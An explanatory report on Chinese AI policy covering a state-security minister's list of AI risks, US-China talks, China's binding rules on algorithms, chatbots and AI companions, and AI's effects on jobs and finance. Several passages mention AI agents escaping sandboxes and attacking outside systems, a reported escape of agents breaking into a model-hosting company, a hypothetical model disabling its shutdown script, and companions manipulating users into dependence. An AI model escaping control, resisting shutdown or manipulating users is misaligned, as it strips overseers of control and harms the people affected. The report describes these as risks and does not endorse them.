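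2. Cyberattacks. AI finds flaws in software and helps write malicious code, so attackers need less skill and money to threaten critical infrastructure.
3. Spying and leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather secrets, and some Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw can also leak data or let an outsider control the device.
4. Unequal technological development. Some countries use blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed systems to hold others back.
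5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify prejudice, it is unclear who is responsible for automated decisions, and the law keeps falling behind.
6. War. Chen thinks AI is turning from a supporting actor into a key one on the battlefield, and gives the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as his example.

Most of the harms that Fu Ying placed at the application level come fifth, after four dangers that mostly come from abroad. An example would be a bank's model wrongly refusing someone a loan.

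In July Xi had urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He presumably meant American restrictions on technology, but Chen's list, which runs from rumours to biased algorithms, also stretches the concept a long way.

### Why political security comes first

Doctrine partly explains the order of Chen's list. Chen asks officials to follow the "holistic approach to national security" (translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*), which treats the security of the Party's rule as the foundation of every other kind of security. An official who lists threats to national security will usually put political security first, whatever he privately fears most, so the order is weak evidence of Chen's own ranking.

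Chen's job may also explain why he left out the risk of an AI system escaping its developers. His ministry gathers intelligence and oversees the secret police (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). At least five of the six risks involve an adversary, such as a foreign spy, a hacker or a government that withholds chips. An escaped AI system has no foreign government behind it, and an intelligence service has few tools for dealing with it.

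AI also makes rumour campaigns cheaper to run. Suppose someone wants 10,000 accounts to spread a false story about a bank failure. If they all post the same text, censors can find one copy and delete the rest automatically. Avoiding that used to take hundreds of people writing different versions. A language model can write 10,000 versions in an afternoon, each in a different voice, and can answer people who reply. Cowhig identifies the threat to the Party as persuasive, varied and apparently human speech produced at almost no cost. Chen mentions that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, so many people there now have such a tool.

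Chen has not always put politics first. In a 2023 article for the same magazine, he called the vulnerability of critical information infrastructure to attack "our biggest hidden risk" and online rumours the most prevalent hazard, according to Liu in the *South China Morning Post*. That article was about online security in general, so he may not have changed his mind about AI. War is a more recent theme in his writing. In April 2026 he had already written about AI in the Iran conflict and called for national security work to move from reacting to threats towards "proactive shaping", as translated by the consultancy Trivium China (2026).

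Halter's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI", 2026) introduces a French translation of Chen's essay and concludes that the Party worries above all about its hold on politics. This fits Chen's essay well but is too strong a claim about the leadership as a whole. At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy director in the CAC, listed five AI risks (Jiemian, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). The second was that leaps in model ability were bringing "extreme" risks of loss of control. She pointed to recent tests in which agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked real systems outside. Illegal and harmful content was only part of her fourth risk.

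Chen's essay came out twelve days later in a magazine that Wang's organisation publishes, so Chen had probably heard of these incidents. The two officials agree that hacking, AI agents that leak data and foreign restrictions on technology are dangers, but they disagree about whether an AI system that acts against its developers belongs on a short list of them. Chen far outranks Wang, but Xi outranks both and has mentioned loss of control.

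### What Chen says about American models

Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He expects hacking to become a contest of AI against AI. Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

In this part of the essay, Chen fears that someone will successfully use a very capable model. Wang Lihong and the American developers who want a slowdown also fear that a model will do things nobody asked for. A model that followed orders perfectly would remove that second danger, but it would make the one Chen fears worse if an enemy gave the orders.

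This helps explain Chen's remedies. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between government departments, stricter security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and warn of them early, faster legislation, and more research into basic theory, chips and software. Most of these would give more power to state bodies that answer to the Party, and the last would make China less dependent on foreign technology. At the start of the essay, Chen calls innovation the main driving force and security the baseline.

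Slowing down would not reduce most of the risks Chen lists. If China held back while others continued, its engineers would have weaker tools for finding security flaws in the power grid before attackers do. More people would be tempted to use foreign chatbots, which he blames for leaks. The technology gap and any military disadvantage would grow. Slower adoption might give lawmakers time to catch up on the fifth risk, and might mean fewer rumours written with Chinese models, although foreign models also write Chinese well. Anyone who accepts Chen's account of the risks has good reason to accept his solution, but his account omits the risk that a more capable Chinese model could escape its developers' control.

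### Rejecting a slowdown, agreeing to talk

The day before Chen's essay came out, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which he said would need China's cooperation. The foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, called the proposal a Cold War tactic.

Beijing had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to continue restricting exports of advanced chips, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). If American developers were a year ahead and everyone agreed to work at half speed, Chinese developers would need two years instead of one to reach today's American level, and longer if they could not buy the best chips. A Chinese leader could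 accept the warnings about AI's dangers and still consider this a bad deal. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and will not put it at risk after years of narrowing the gap.

Amodei was asking China to join a slowdown that his own president didn't want either. Donald Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" that same month.

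Yet the two governments kept talking. They had agreed to cooperate on "AI guardrails" at Trump's summit in Beijing in May, according to Wang, and they launched an AI dialogue that month. In September China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel on "super intelligence". A dialogue and an incident channel are easier to accept than a slowdown because neither side has to give up any capability.

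A channel could still be valuable. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. If similar agents broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chen's ministry would see a skilled attack coming from American computers and might reasonably conclude that the US government was behind it. A quick message from Washington explaining what had happened and how to block the agents could prevent retaliation. The channel would not make an escape less likely, however, and it would help only if OpenAI noticed the escape and told the US government, and if Beijing believed the message.

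It is still unclear how the channel will work, in particular what counts as an incident, how quickly each side must report one, and whether companies have to tell their governments. In mid-October Concordia AI was discussing the next steps for the talks after Xi and Trump had met again, and by the end of the month it was analysing new Chinese export controls on AI. Chinese attitudes to a slowdown have not visibly softened, and the government adviser Gao Wen was still rejecting the idea in December.

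Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks neither the Chinese nor the US government is ready for a loss-of-control incident. Su thinks China might respond better than the United States, because its government has more power over infrastructure and business. That power would help it shut down a data centre in China, but would help much less if local officials hid the problem from Beijing or if copies of the system were running abroad.

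### Is China's dilemma control against speed?

Channing Lee argues that the main tension in China is between control and speed, while in America it is between safety and speed. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published her paper, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, in September 2026.

Chen's essay supports her view. His first worry is what AI will do to the Party's authority, and his remedy is more supervision. Xi also presents the choice as one about speed. He compares AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", which lets him avoid choosing between the two.

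The thesis fits less well with the official texts on loss of control, such as the Framework's warnings about AI that copies itself and seeks power. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, mentioned in the Reuters report, the Framework's principle on loss of control is meant to guard against threats to human survival, including a scenario of AI "breaking loose". In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk in their guidelines for AI agents. An American safety researcher would recognise all of these as safety concerns. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

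Whether these texts support Lee's thesis therefore depends on what "control" means. If it means the Party's control over information and society, the thesis is clear, but the texts count against it because they express a second worry that has little to do with the Party. If it also covers human control over AI, the texts fit the thesis, but the contrast with America largely disappears, because keeping AI under human control is a large part of what Americans mean by safety.

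The American side of Lee's comparison has a similar problem. Safety versus speed fairly describes the argument between Amodei and his critics, but not the view of a president who thinks the danger is a hoax. Lee may be comparing a public debate in America with official priorities in China.

Control and speed don't always conflict in China either. When Chen asks for Chinese chips and software, he wants faster progress because it would give China more control. In 2024 Sheehan found that Beijing's growing concern about safety was similarly linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Control and speed conflict more clearly over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Neither the developer nor the Party can recall such a model after its release. Leaders who put control first, in either sense, would be wary of these models, but Xi encouraged open source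 in his speech. He seems willing to give up some control for faster innovation and more influence abroad. The loss of control is smaller within China, where regulators can still act against a company that offers the model to the public.

### Under whose control?

Human control of AI means that people can direct, correct and stop a system. It is different from Party control of society, which means that the Communist Party can decide what people may say, publish and organise, and a country can lose either one without losing the other.

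The Party's control over information and human control over AI can fail separately. Suppose a Chinese chatbot tells a user that Taiwan is an independent country, and its developer finds the answer the same evening, switches the model off and retrains it. The Party's control over information has slipped, but people still control the AI. Now suppose another model always gives the approved answer about Taiwan but disables its shutdown script when an engineer tries to end a task. Censors would find nothing wrong with it, although the people in charge can no longer be sure of stopping it. Detecting both failures therefore requires separate tests of a model's political answers and of whether engineers can shut it down.

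Some official statements make clear which kind of control they mean. Wang Lihong described agents that escape from test environments and attack outside systems, a danger unrelated to ideology. The May guidelines for agents say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. Chen, by contrast, warns about political and ideological security.

Xi's speech is much less clear. In a single sentence, he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. An early-warning system could watch for models that copy themselves, posts that criticise the Party, or both. It is also unclear which humans he means by "human control". The phrase could describe a model that obeys only the security services or one that obeys only its user, though the Party would object to the second if the user wanted help organising a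 protest.

The slogan "safe and controllable" (安全可控) has the same ambiguity, and so does Chen's proposed monitoring platform, which could have the same name and budget whether its staff track only rumours or also collect reports of AI agents that ignore instructions. If they also collect those reports, the platform could be one of the more useful safety measures in the country. Otherwise, it will strengthen the Party without making AI any easier to stop.

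## Which present fears lie behind China's binding AI rules?

China has issued five main sets of binding rules for public online AI services. The fears behind them are mostly about the content AI produces, people being deceived by it, and how companies use it on their customers and workers. Political content comes first in several of the rules, but censorship does little to explain the clauses on delivery riders, unfair prices and chatbot companions.

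### From news feeds to chatbots

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They apply to software that picks videos, ranks search results or dispatches orders, according to a 2026 overview of China's AI rules by the law firm Han Kun. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. Other duties have little to do with politics, such as the ban on charging customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits and the requirement to let users turn off personalised recommendations.

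Rules on AI-made text, voices, images and virtual people followed in January 2023. The fear behind them was already present in 2019, when the CAC brought in rules on online audio and video. In published answers to reporters that year, the CAC warned that people could use deepfakes to endanger national security, disrupt social stability and infringe the rights of others, and it named "political security" among the risks.

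Seven government bodies jointly issued the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. An official question-and-answer document on the measures first cites a Politburo call to take the development of general AI seriously and guard against its risks. It then names only present problems: false information, misuse of personal information, poor data security and bias. The measures also require AI-made content to uphold "core socialist values".

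The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, was much stricter and covered AI from development onwards. Kawashima Fujio of Kobe University (2025) describes an abrupt turn towards innovation between that draft and the final measures in July. The final measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-made content, both visibly and in the file's data, to address the fear that it will deceive people. In April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label such content effectively (Jiang 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The newest of the five sets of rules covers AI companions and took effect in July 2026.

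### What a company must do before it opens a chatbot to the public

The 2023 measures don't apply to a chatbot that a company builds only for its own staff, but they do once the company offers it to the public. The details are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) gives in English. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself. But regulators use it when they process filings, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval.

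1. **Check the training data.** Staff sample each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. They may not use a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
2. **Build the tests.** The company needs at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, which it updates monthly. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
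3. **Test the model.** People judge the answers to at least 1,000 of the test questions, and software does the same. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of those it should answer.
4. **Prepare the service.** The company sets up a complaints channel with deadlines, hires people to monitor the service and protects minors. Users must be able to stop the company from training on what they type. If this is a menu option, it can be no more than four clicks away.
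5. **Assess and file.** A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, this includes chatbots that are open to everyone.
6. **Keep checking.** After launch, the company watches for attacks and tests again after every important update.

A service built on a model that another company has already filed can usually use a simpler registration process. The law firm Bird & Bird (2025) counted 93 newly filed and 74 newly registered services in the CAC's announcements in mid-2025.

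The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
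| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, loss of privacy, use of someone's likeness | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine and finance | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content too unreliable to help | 20 |

A chatbot can't pass both sets of questions about refusal by avoiding politics altogether, because the questions it should answer include some on China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. The developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which is harder than training it to refuse.

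The 90% pass mark is fairly loose because it pools all the risks. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 badly would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The same arithmetic applies to subversion, though a regulator would be very unlikely to accept that result. CSET also doubts that regulators can enforce the strictest parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

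None of the 31 risks is about a model that deceives its testers or resists shutdown, and none explicitly covers help with hacking or biological weapons. The compulsory tests mainly cover what a model says to ordinary users today.

### The delivery riders

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food delivery. It described how the platforms' software kept cutting the time allowed for each order, until riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid penalties. The article spread widely, and the two big platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, almost immediately promised to give riders more time.

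Officials took longer to respond. In July 2021 seven bodies, including the CAC, told food delivery platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm". In August the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. An article in the final rules requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours, rewards and penalties.

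The anger came before the rules, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused them. The CAC had objected to what news apps recommended well before 2020, so it would quite possibly have regulated algorithms even if nobody had written about delivery riders. There is better evidence that the anger shaped the rules' article on workers, which covers the practices *Renwu* had exposed. The CAC had signed guidance on the same practices a month before the draft rules. Without the scandal, the rules would probably have covered news feeds and perhaps prices, but not delivery scheduling.

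The riders' situation probably changed part of the rules but was not the reason for the rules as a whole. The case for its influence would be much stronger if a drafter's account mentioned the riders. The article gives little detail on how much time a rider should get, and a platform can claim to have "improved" an algorithm without letting riders slow down.

### Companions, dependence and self-harm

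The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. It issued the final text with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026 as Order No. 21, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Providers may not flatter users into dependence or emotionally manipulate them into bad decisions. An AI companion must remind the user of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When the user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and not try to keep the conversation going.

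The table shows that the text changed a good deal between the December draft and the final version in April. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) is the source for the draft. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full final text into Japanese.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, which leaves out ordinary customer service, work and study tools |
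| Training on users' chats | Only with each user's separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| A user talks of self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | The provider must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's permission | No virtual partners or relatives; under-14s need a parent's consent for other companion services |
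| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and clear warnings |

Most of these changes eased the requirements on companies, but protection for minors became stricter. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the CAC would soften the rule on training data, since nearly all the companies train on users' chats. The draft also aimed to prevent "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控), but the same article in the final version omits the phrase. Because the rule is about companion chatbots, "loss of control" is very unlikely to have meant an AI that escapes its developers.

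The best-documented influence on the rules is a case from the United States. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after sharing suicidal thoughts with a character on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Singer and Sheehan report that people in Chinese policy circles often cite this case. They say this attention led the standards committee TC260 to add dependence on human-like AI to version 2.0 of its Framework in September 2025, and that the draft rules addressed this concern. Han Kun's January 2026 commentary on the draft cites media reports that extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent. Neither source quotes a drafter.

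The evidence for a Chinese trigger is weaker. Singer and Sheehan knew of no Chinese case with comparable publicity by February 2026. Shanghai's regulator summoned the operator of the companion app Zhumengdao in June 2025 over sexually suggestive content, according to Caixin Global (2025). A state research centre surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025 and found that over 20% preferred talking to AI and did not want to talk to real people. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quoted the survey on the day the rules took effect. This shows how the state news agency justified the rules, but not whether the survey influenced the drafters. In May, OECD's *AI Virtual Companion Apps Expose Minors to Sexual and Violent Content* (2026) collected reports that companion apps were showing minors such material, but these came too late to affect the text of the rules.

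China already limits how long minors may play video games, and its rules for AI companions use much the same methods. Officials who were used to treating screens as addictive probably needed less persuading to regulate AI companions than American officials did.

The loudest public anger was a reaction to the rules themselves. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, gave users about ten days' notice before shutting down the characters they had created. Tencent's Yuanbao had already shut down its user-created characters on 30 June. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that people on the social platform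 Rednote mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents of small children were relieved.

The final text did not require these shutdowns. It bans virtual partners for minors but allows them for adults. But "sustained emotional interaction" is a vague term, and the big companies seem to have decided that removing the characters was safer than arguing about what it covers. ByteDance sent its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app it also owns, and smaller apps kept operating. If users move to apps with weaker safeguards, the shutdowns may not have reduced dependence.

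### How a complaint reaches a regulator

Suppose a mother finds that her 13-year-old son has a virtual girlfriend on his phone. She can complain to the app's operator, which must provide an easy way to complain, publish a deadline for responding and tell her the result. If the app has at least 100,000 monthly users or a million registered users, the operator must also carry out a safety assessment, which includes how it handled complaints. It submits the assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC, which reviews these reports every year and can inspect the company.

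This route is slow, and the company writes the report. The mother can also go straight to the authorities. After the July shutdowns, some users organised a campaign to phone officials and companies. Regulators sometimes ask for complaints too. TechNode (2025) reported that during a national campaign against AI misuse in 2025, Xiaohongshu (Rednote) and the video site Bilibili opened channels for reporting harmful AI content.

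Regulators can usually summon the company's managers, order changes within a deadline or suspend the service. Fines under the companion rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and can reach 200,000 yuan (about $29,500) if someone's life or health has been harmed. ByteDance would hardly notice such a sum, but a suspension or removal from the app stores would cost it far more, which helps explain why the large companies moved so quickly.

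The public still has little power to demand a new rule, because no independent group can gather similar complaints and press the CAC to act on them. A magazine article did something similar for the riders. The feminist group that reported tutorials for making sexual deepfakes got no result, though its complaint was about something already illegal.

### Is it really about political content?

Many foreign observers regard China's AI rules as censorship with some consumer protection added, and there is good evidence for this view. The duty to file depends on whether a service can shape opinion or mobilise people, not on how badly it might hurt someone. The standard requires developers to have at least 200 keywords for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for the other 14 risks. The list of bans in the companion rules begins with threats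 to national security and attempts to overthrow the socialist system, while self-harm appears in the second item. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also puts political security first.

But nearly every Chinese internet rule opens with the same political bans, so their place at the top of a new one is weak evidence of why it was written. The standard's first group also includes obscenity, violence and harmful false information, which worry governments of all kinds.

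The provisions each rule added suggest that regulators were worried about more than political content. Chinese chatbots have had to uphold core socialist values since 2023, so the CAC didn't need a two-hour reminder or a ban on virtual girlfriends for teenagers in 2025 to control political content. The bans on unfair prices and the article on riders' hours don't help with censorship either. Singer and Sheehan regard the companion rules as a move well beyond the early focus on content controls, and the text of the rules supports that view.

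Security was probably not the main motive for the rules, because most of the specific duties in the final text concern minors, dependence, crises and privacy. Still, defenders of the censorship view can reasonably reply that a companion can influence political beliefs. Siskind and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue that the US government should not judge AI companions only as consumer products if they can shape what large numbers of people believe. Chinese officials may well reason the same way, and the final text does require an assessment when a service may threaten national security. Many Chinese people also suspect that the government wants women to give up AI boyfriends and have children. That was probably not the main motive either. Nothing in the text supports it, though officials might not say so if it were true.

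The second reply is that the Party listens to complaints because it fears unrest, so even consumer protection is political. If so, officials should respond more to the size and visibility of the anger than to the seriousness of the harm. The riders' case fits this well, since millions of people did the work and hundreds of millions ordered from them. The failed reports of deepfakes fit too, because the harm was serious but affected a small group. The companion rules don't fit, because no mass protest preceded them and they upset many people who had been content.

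Published enforcement cases mostly concern people's welfare. During the 2025 campaign in Shanghai, the regulator's targets included apps that undress people in photographs, cloned faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. Platforms removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. In August 2026 the regulator summoned six platforms for failing to protect minors from harmful content, according to MLex's *Shanghai summons six platforms in national online child-protection crackdown* (2026). But published cases are a biased sample, because companies filter political content before launch and regulators have little reason to publicize the answers that were blocked.

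Some of the disagreement comes from treating censorship and welfare as opposites. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University (2026) compared the Chinese draft with companion laws in New York and California, and found that the American laws leave relationships with AI to the user's judgement except in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the product. An official who thinks the state should protect people from bad ideas may see little difference between that and protecting them from bad habits. The final companion rules show this overlap by also requiring a virtual friend's training data to conform to core socialist values.

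## How have risks in jobs, finance, healthcare and city management shaped rules?

In all four areas, the binding rules mostly keep a person or an organisation responsible for what AI does. For example, an employer remains responsible for dismissing a worker, a bank for refusing a loan, and a doctor for signing a prescription. Few of these rules limit how quickly AI spreads. The State Council wants AI to spread very quickly, and much of the newer official guidance is meant to prevent serious problems as it does.

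### What has to reach 70%

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) ordered every ministry and province to carry out the AI+ initiative, a plan to put AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its best-known targets are adoption rates of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

The State Council's plan, *国务院关于深入实施"人工智能+"行动的意见*, sets the 70% target for applications "such as new-generation smart terminals and agents" (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用). Elsewhere in the plan, smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home devices and wearables. The plan sets no adoption rate for hospitals, banks or local governments. People often misreport what its percentages measure. For example, *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), an article in a state newspaper, gives the target as 70%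 for AI applications in the six fields, which could suggest that 70% of hospitals or city offices must use AI.

It also didn't say what the 70% is a share of. Suppose a city has a million adults, of whom 720,000 own a phone with AI features and 150,000 use an agent. The city has met the target, at 72%, if officials count phones, but has reached only 15% if they count agents. An official whose career depends on the number will presumably count phones, so the target may do less to push AI into risky work than it seems to.

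The pressure is still real, because local governments compete to beat the national dates. Chongqing's *重庆市推动"人工智能+"行动方案* (2025) aims for over 70% adoption by 2026 and over 80% by 2027. The city's later five-year plan, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划* (2026), sets 2030 as the date for "basically" completing its system for AI safety and supervision, four years after the first adoption target, though the city already has some supervision. Guangdong started before the national plan, publishing *"人工智能+"应用场景（第一批）* in April 2025, a list of 30 kinds of AI use to expand in manufacturing, education, healthcare and safety.

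The State Council did urge some caution. It wanted AI in diagnosis to spread "in an orderly fashion" and AI in government to advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way, and it asked officials to steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. But it also asked for better systems for tolerating trial and error, which a hospital or city office could read as permission to take risks. It also encouraged AI that offers emotional comfort and companionship, the kind of product that the CAC restricted eight months later.

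The plan is an instruction to officials, and a company cannot be fined for ignoring it. Ministries turn it into plans for their own sectors. The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies, including the CAC, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) for factories. The planning and energy authorities issued a plan for energy in 2025. The same bodies are therefore responsible for promoting AI in a sector and for noticing when it does harm there.

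### Jobs

Officials mainly fear that AI will remove jobs faster than people can move into new ones. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told the *Beijing Daily* that the internet's main value was connecting people, whereas AI's strength is replacing them. He thinks that if the change is gradual, workers can retrain or move to another industry, and the risk is manageable (*防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击*, 2026). He also sees no need to exaggerate the anxiety, because the Chinese state can control the pace of change.

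There is still little Chinese evidence on whether AI displaces workers. In a policy brief from Liaoning University, Gao, Yuan and Li (2026) report that manufacturers that adopt AI need fewer workers, and that the remaining demand is shifting towards high-skilled and low-skilled workers. In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, the Peking University economists Li and Wang (2026) review the research on AI and inequality and conclude that the effect depends on whether firms actually use the technology, which tasks it takes over and how firms reorganise. They call for better measurement of actual use and more research on young people in entry-level jobs. In a press commentary, Qiu Chaoyi (2026) expects AI to take over some standardised and entry-level jobs, but notes that China's cities added 12.67 million jobs in 2025.

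The government has put avoiding mass unemployment at the centre of its policy. In June 2026 it published an employment plan to 2030, *实施就业优先战略"十五五"规划*, which makes the absence of large-scale unemployment the "bottom line" (底线). On 16 October, the State Council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and jobs, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026). They contain 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

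Two of these tasks could slow displacement. The first is to reduce the number of workers AI replaces. Officials should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and be careful about how widely and how fast it enters labour-intensive industries. The General Office also "encourages" companies to try out a buffer period, in which they warn affected workers before a large rollout and help them find other work. The second task is to assess employment risk. Officials must do this when they review AI projects that need market access and could eliminate many jobs. For other projects, they do it "in light of actual conditions".

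Workers can't enforce any of this. The word "encourage" creates no duty, and the General Office set no length for the buffer period. The assessment comes closest to a real constraint, but the guidelines tell officials to organise support for people who lose their jobs, without telling them to reject projects that would destroy a lot of jobs. If a logistics company wanted to replace 3,000 sorters in a city over six months, an assessment would probably give the labour bureau time to arrange training and unemployment benefits. It might also lead an official to ask for a slower schedule, but the company could still go ahead.

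The Party leadership had already set the direction when Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, proposed an AI employment impact assessment in early 2026, though he may have helped with the details. *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* reports that a meeting of the Party's Central Committee asked for better employment impact assessments in October 2025. The labour ministry then announced in January 2026 that a document on AI and jobs was coming, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026).

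Workers have done better in court, under a law that isn't about AI. China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, lets an employer end a contract if the "objective circumstances" on which it was based have changed so much that it cannot continue, and the two sides fail to agree on a new one. Employers who replace people with AI have argued that their circumstances changed in this way.

*公司以"AI替岗"为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026), a *China Youth Daily* report, describes the best-documented case, which comes from Guangzhou. A graphic designer named Wei had worked for a technology company for three years when it brought in AI drawing software and abolished his post. The company discussed only severance with him and paid him about 41,000 yuan. Wei lost at arbitration, the compulsory first step, and then sued. A district court found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him about 35,000 yuan more, and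 Guangzhou's intermediate court rejected the company's appeal.

Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge, gave two main reasons. A change in objective circumstances must be unforeseeable and outside the company's control, but this company had chosen to adopt AI. Even after such a change, the employer must first try to agree on a new role with the employee. The company still employed designers for complete projects, and Wei said he would have accepted such a post. He had also received no training in working with AI.

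A court in Hangzhou also ruled against an employer that had dismissed a worker after automating his job. Beijing's labour authorities published a similar arbitration decision as a model case in December 2025, so not all arbitrators reason like those in Guangzhou. The headline of a *New York Times* article published in Japanese by Tōyō Keizai (2026) presents such rulings as a sign of what the government wants. That interpretation seems likely to be right, because authorities choose which cases to publicise. But a ruling in one city doesn't formally bind judges in another.

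The protection is also narrower than the headlines suggest. Severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, doubled if the dismissal is unlawful. Wei's total of about 76,000 yuan was worth roughly six months' pay, and a company that expects software to do the work for years may consider that an acceptable cost. Someone unlawfully dismissed after a single year would get two months' pay. A worker can ask for the job back instead, but a court will order this only if the contract can still be performed. The law also does not protect graduates whom a company never hires because AI now does the junior work. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reports that the rulings have not ended the worry, and this gap may be one reason.

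Lawyers disagree about whether the law needs to change. Hong Guibin, a Shanghai employment lawyer, told the *China Youth Daily* that these disputes do not reveal a gap in the system, because employers already have to consult workers and try to place them elsewhere. Yin Feiyang, a doctoral student in law, thinks the old rule fits badly because it was written for outside shocks. He would add an explicit duty to retrain or resettle workers replaced by AI. His proposal would help most in companies like Wei's, which have other work to offer.

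### Finance

A bank's model can fail by itself, as with the lending model that turns down people who would have repaid. Since 2020, binding measures on internet loans from China's banking regulator (now the National Financial Regulatory Administration) have required banks to test, review and monitor their risk models and to retire those that stop working. Banks may not outsource the management of these models, and their staff must recheck some automatic decisions. The regulator lets each bank decide what triggers a recheck, so a bank could technically comply while rechecking few refusals, which would save money but leave most of the mistaken refusals uncorrected.

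The second fear is that many firms will make the same mistake at once. *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* (Li, Qi and Fang, 2026), a paper on assessing the risks of generative AI, describes several financial institutions that rely on one flawed trading model. They all sell together, which pushes prices down and makes the market more volatile.

This danger is hard to catch. Suppose ten funds each hold 10 billion yuan of the same shares, and each fund's model has a one in ten chance of selling them all on a given day. If the models are independent, an average of one fund sells per day, and all ten sell on the same day about once in ten billion days. If all ten use the same model, they all sell on one day in ten and dump 100 billion yuan of shares. Average sales are 10 billion yuan a day in both cases, and each fund's own tests would give the same results, so only someone who can see several models at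 once could spot the similarity that creates the danger.

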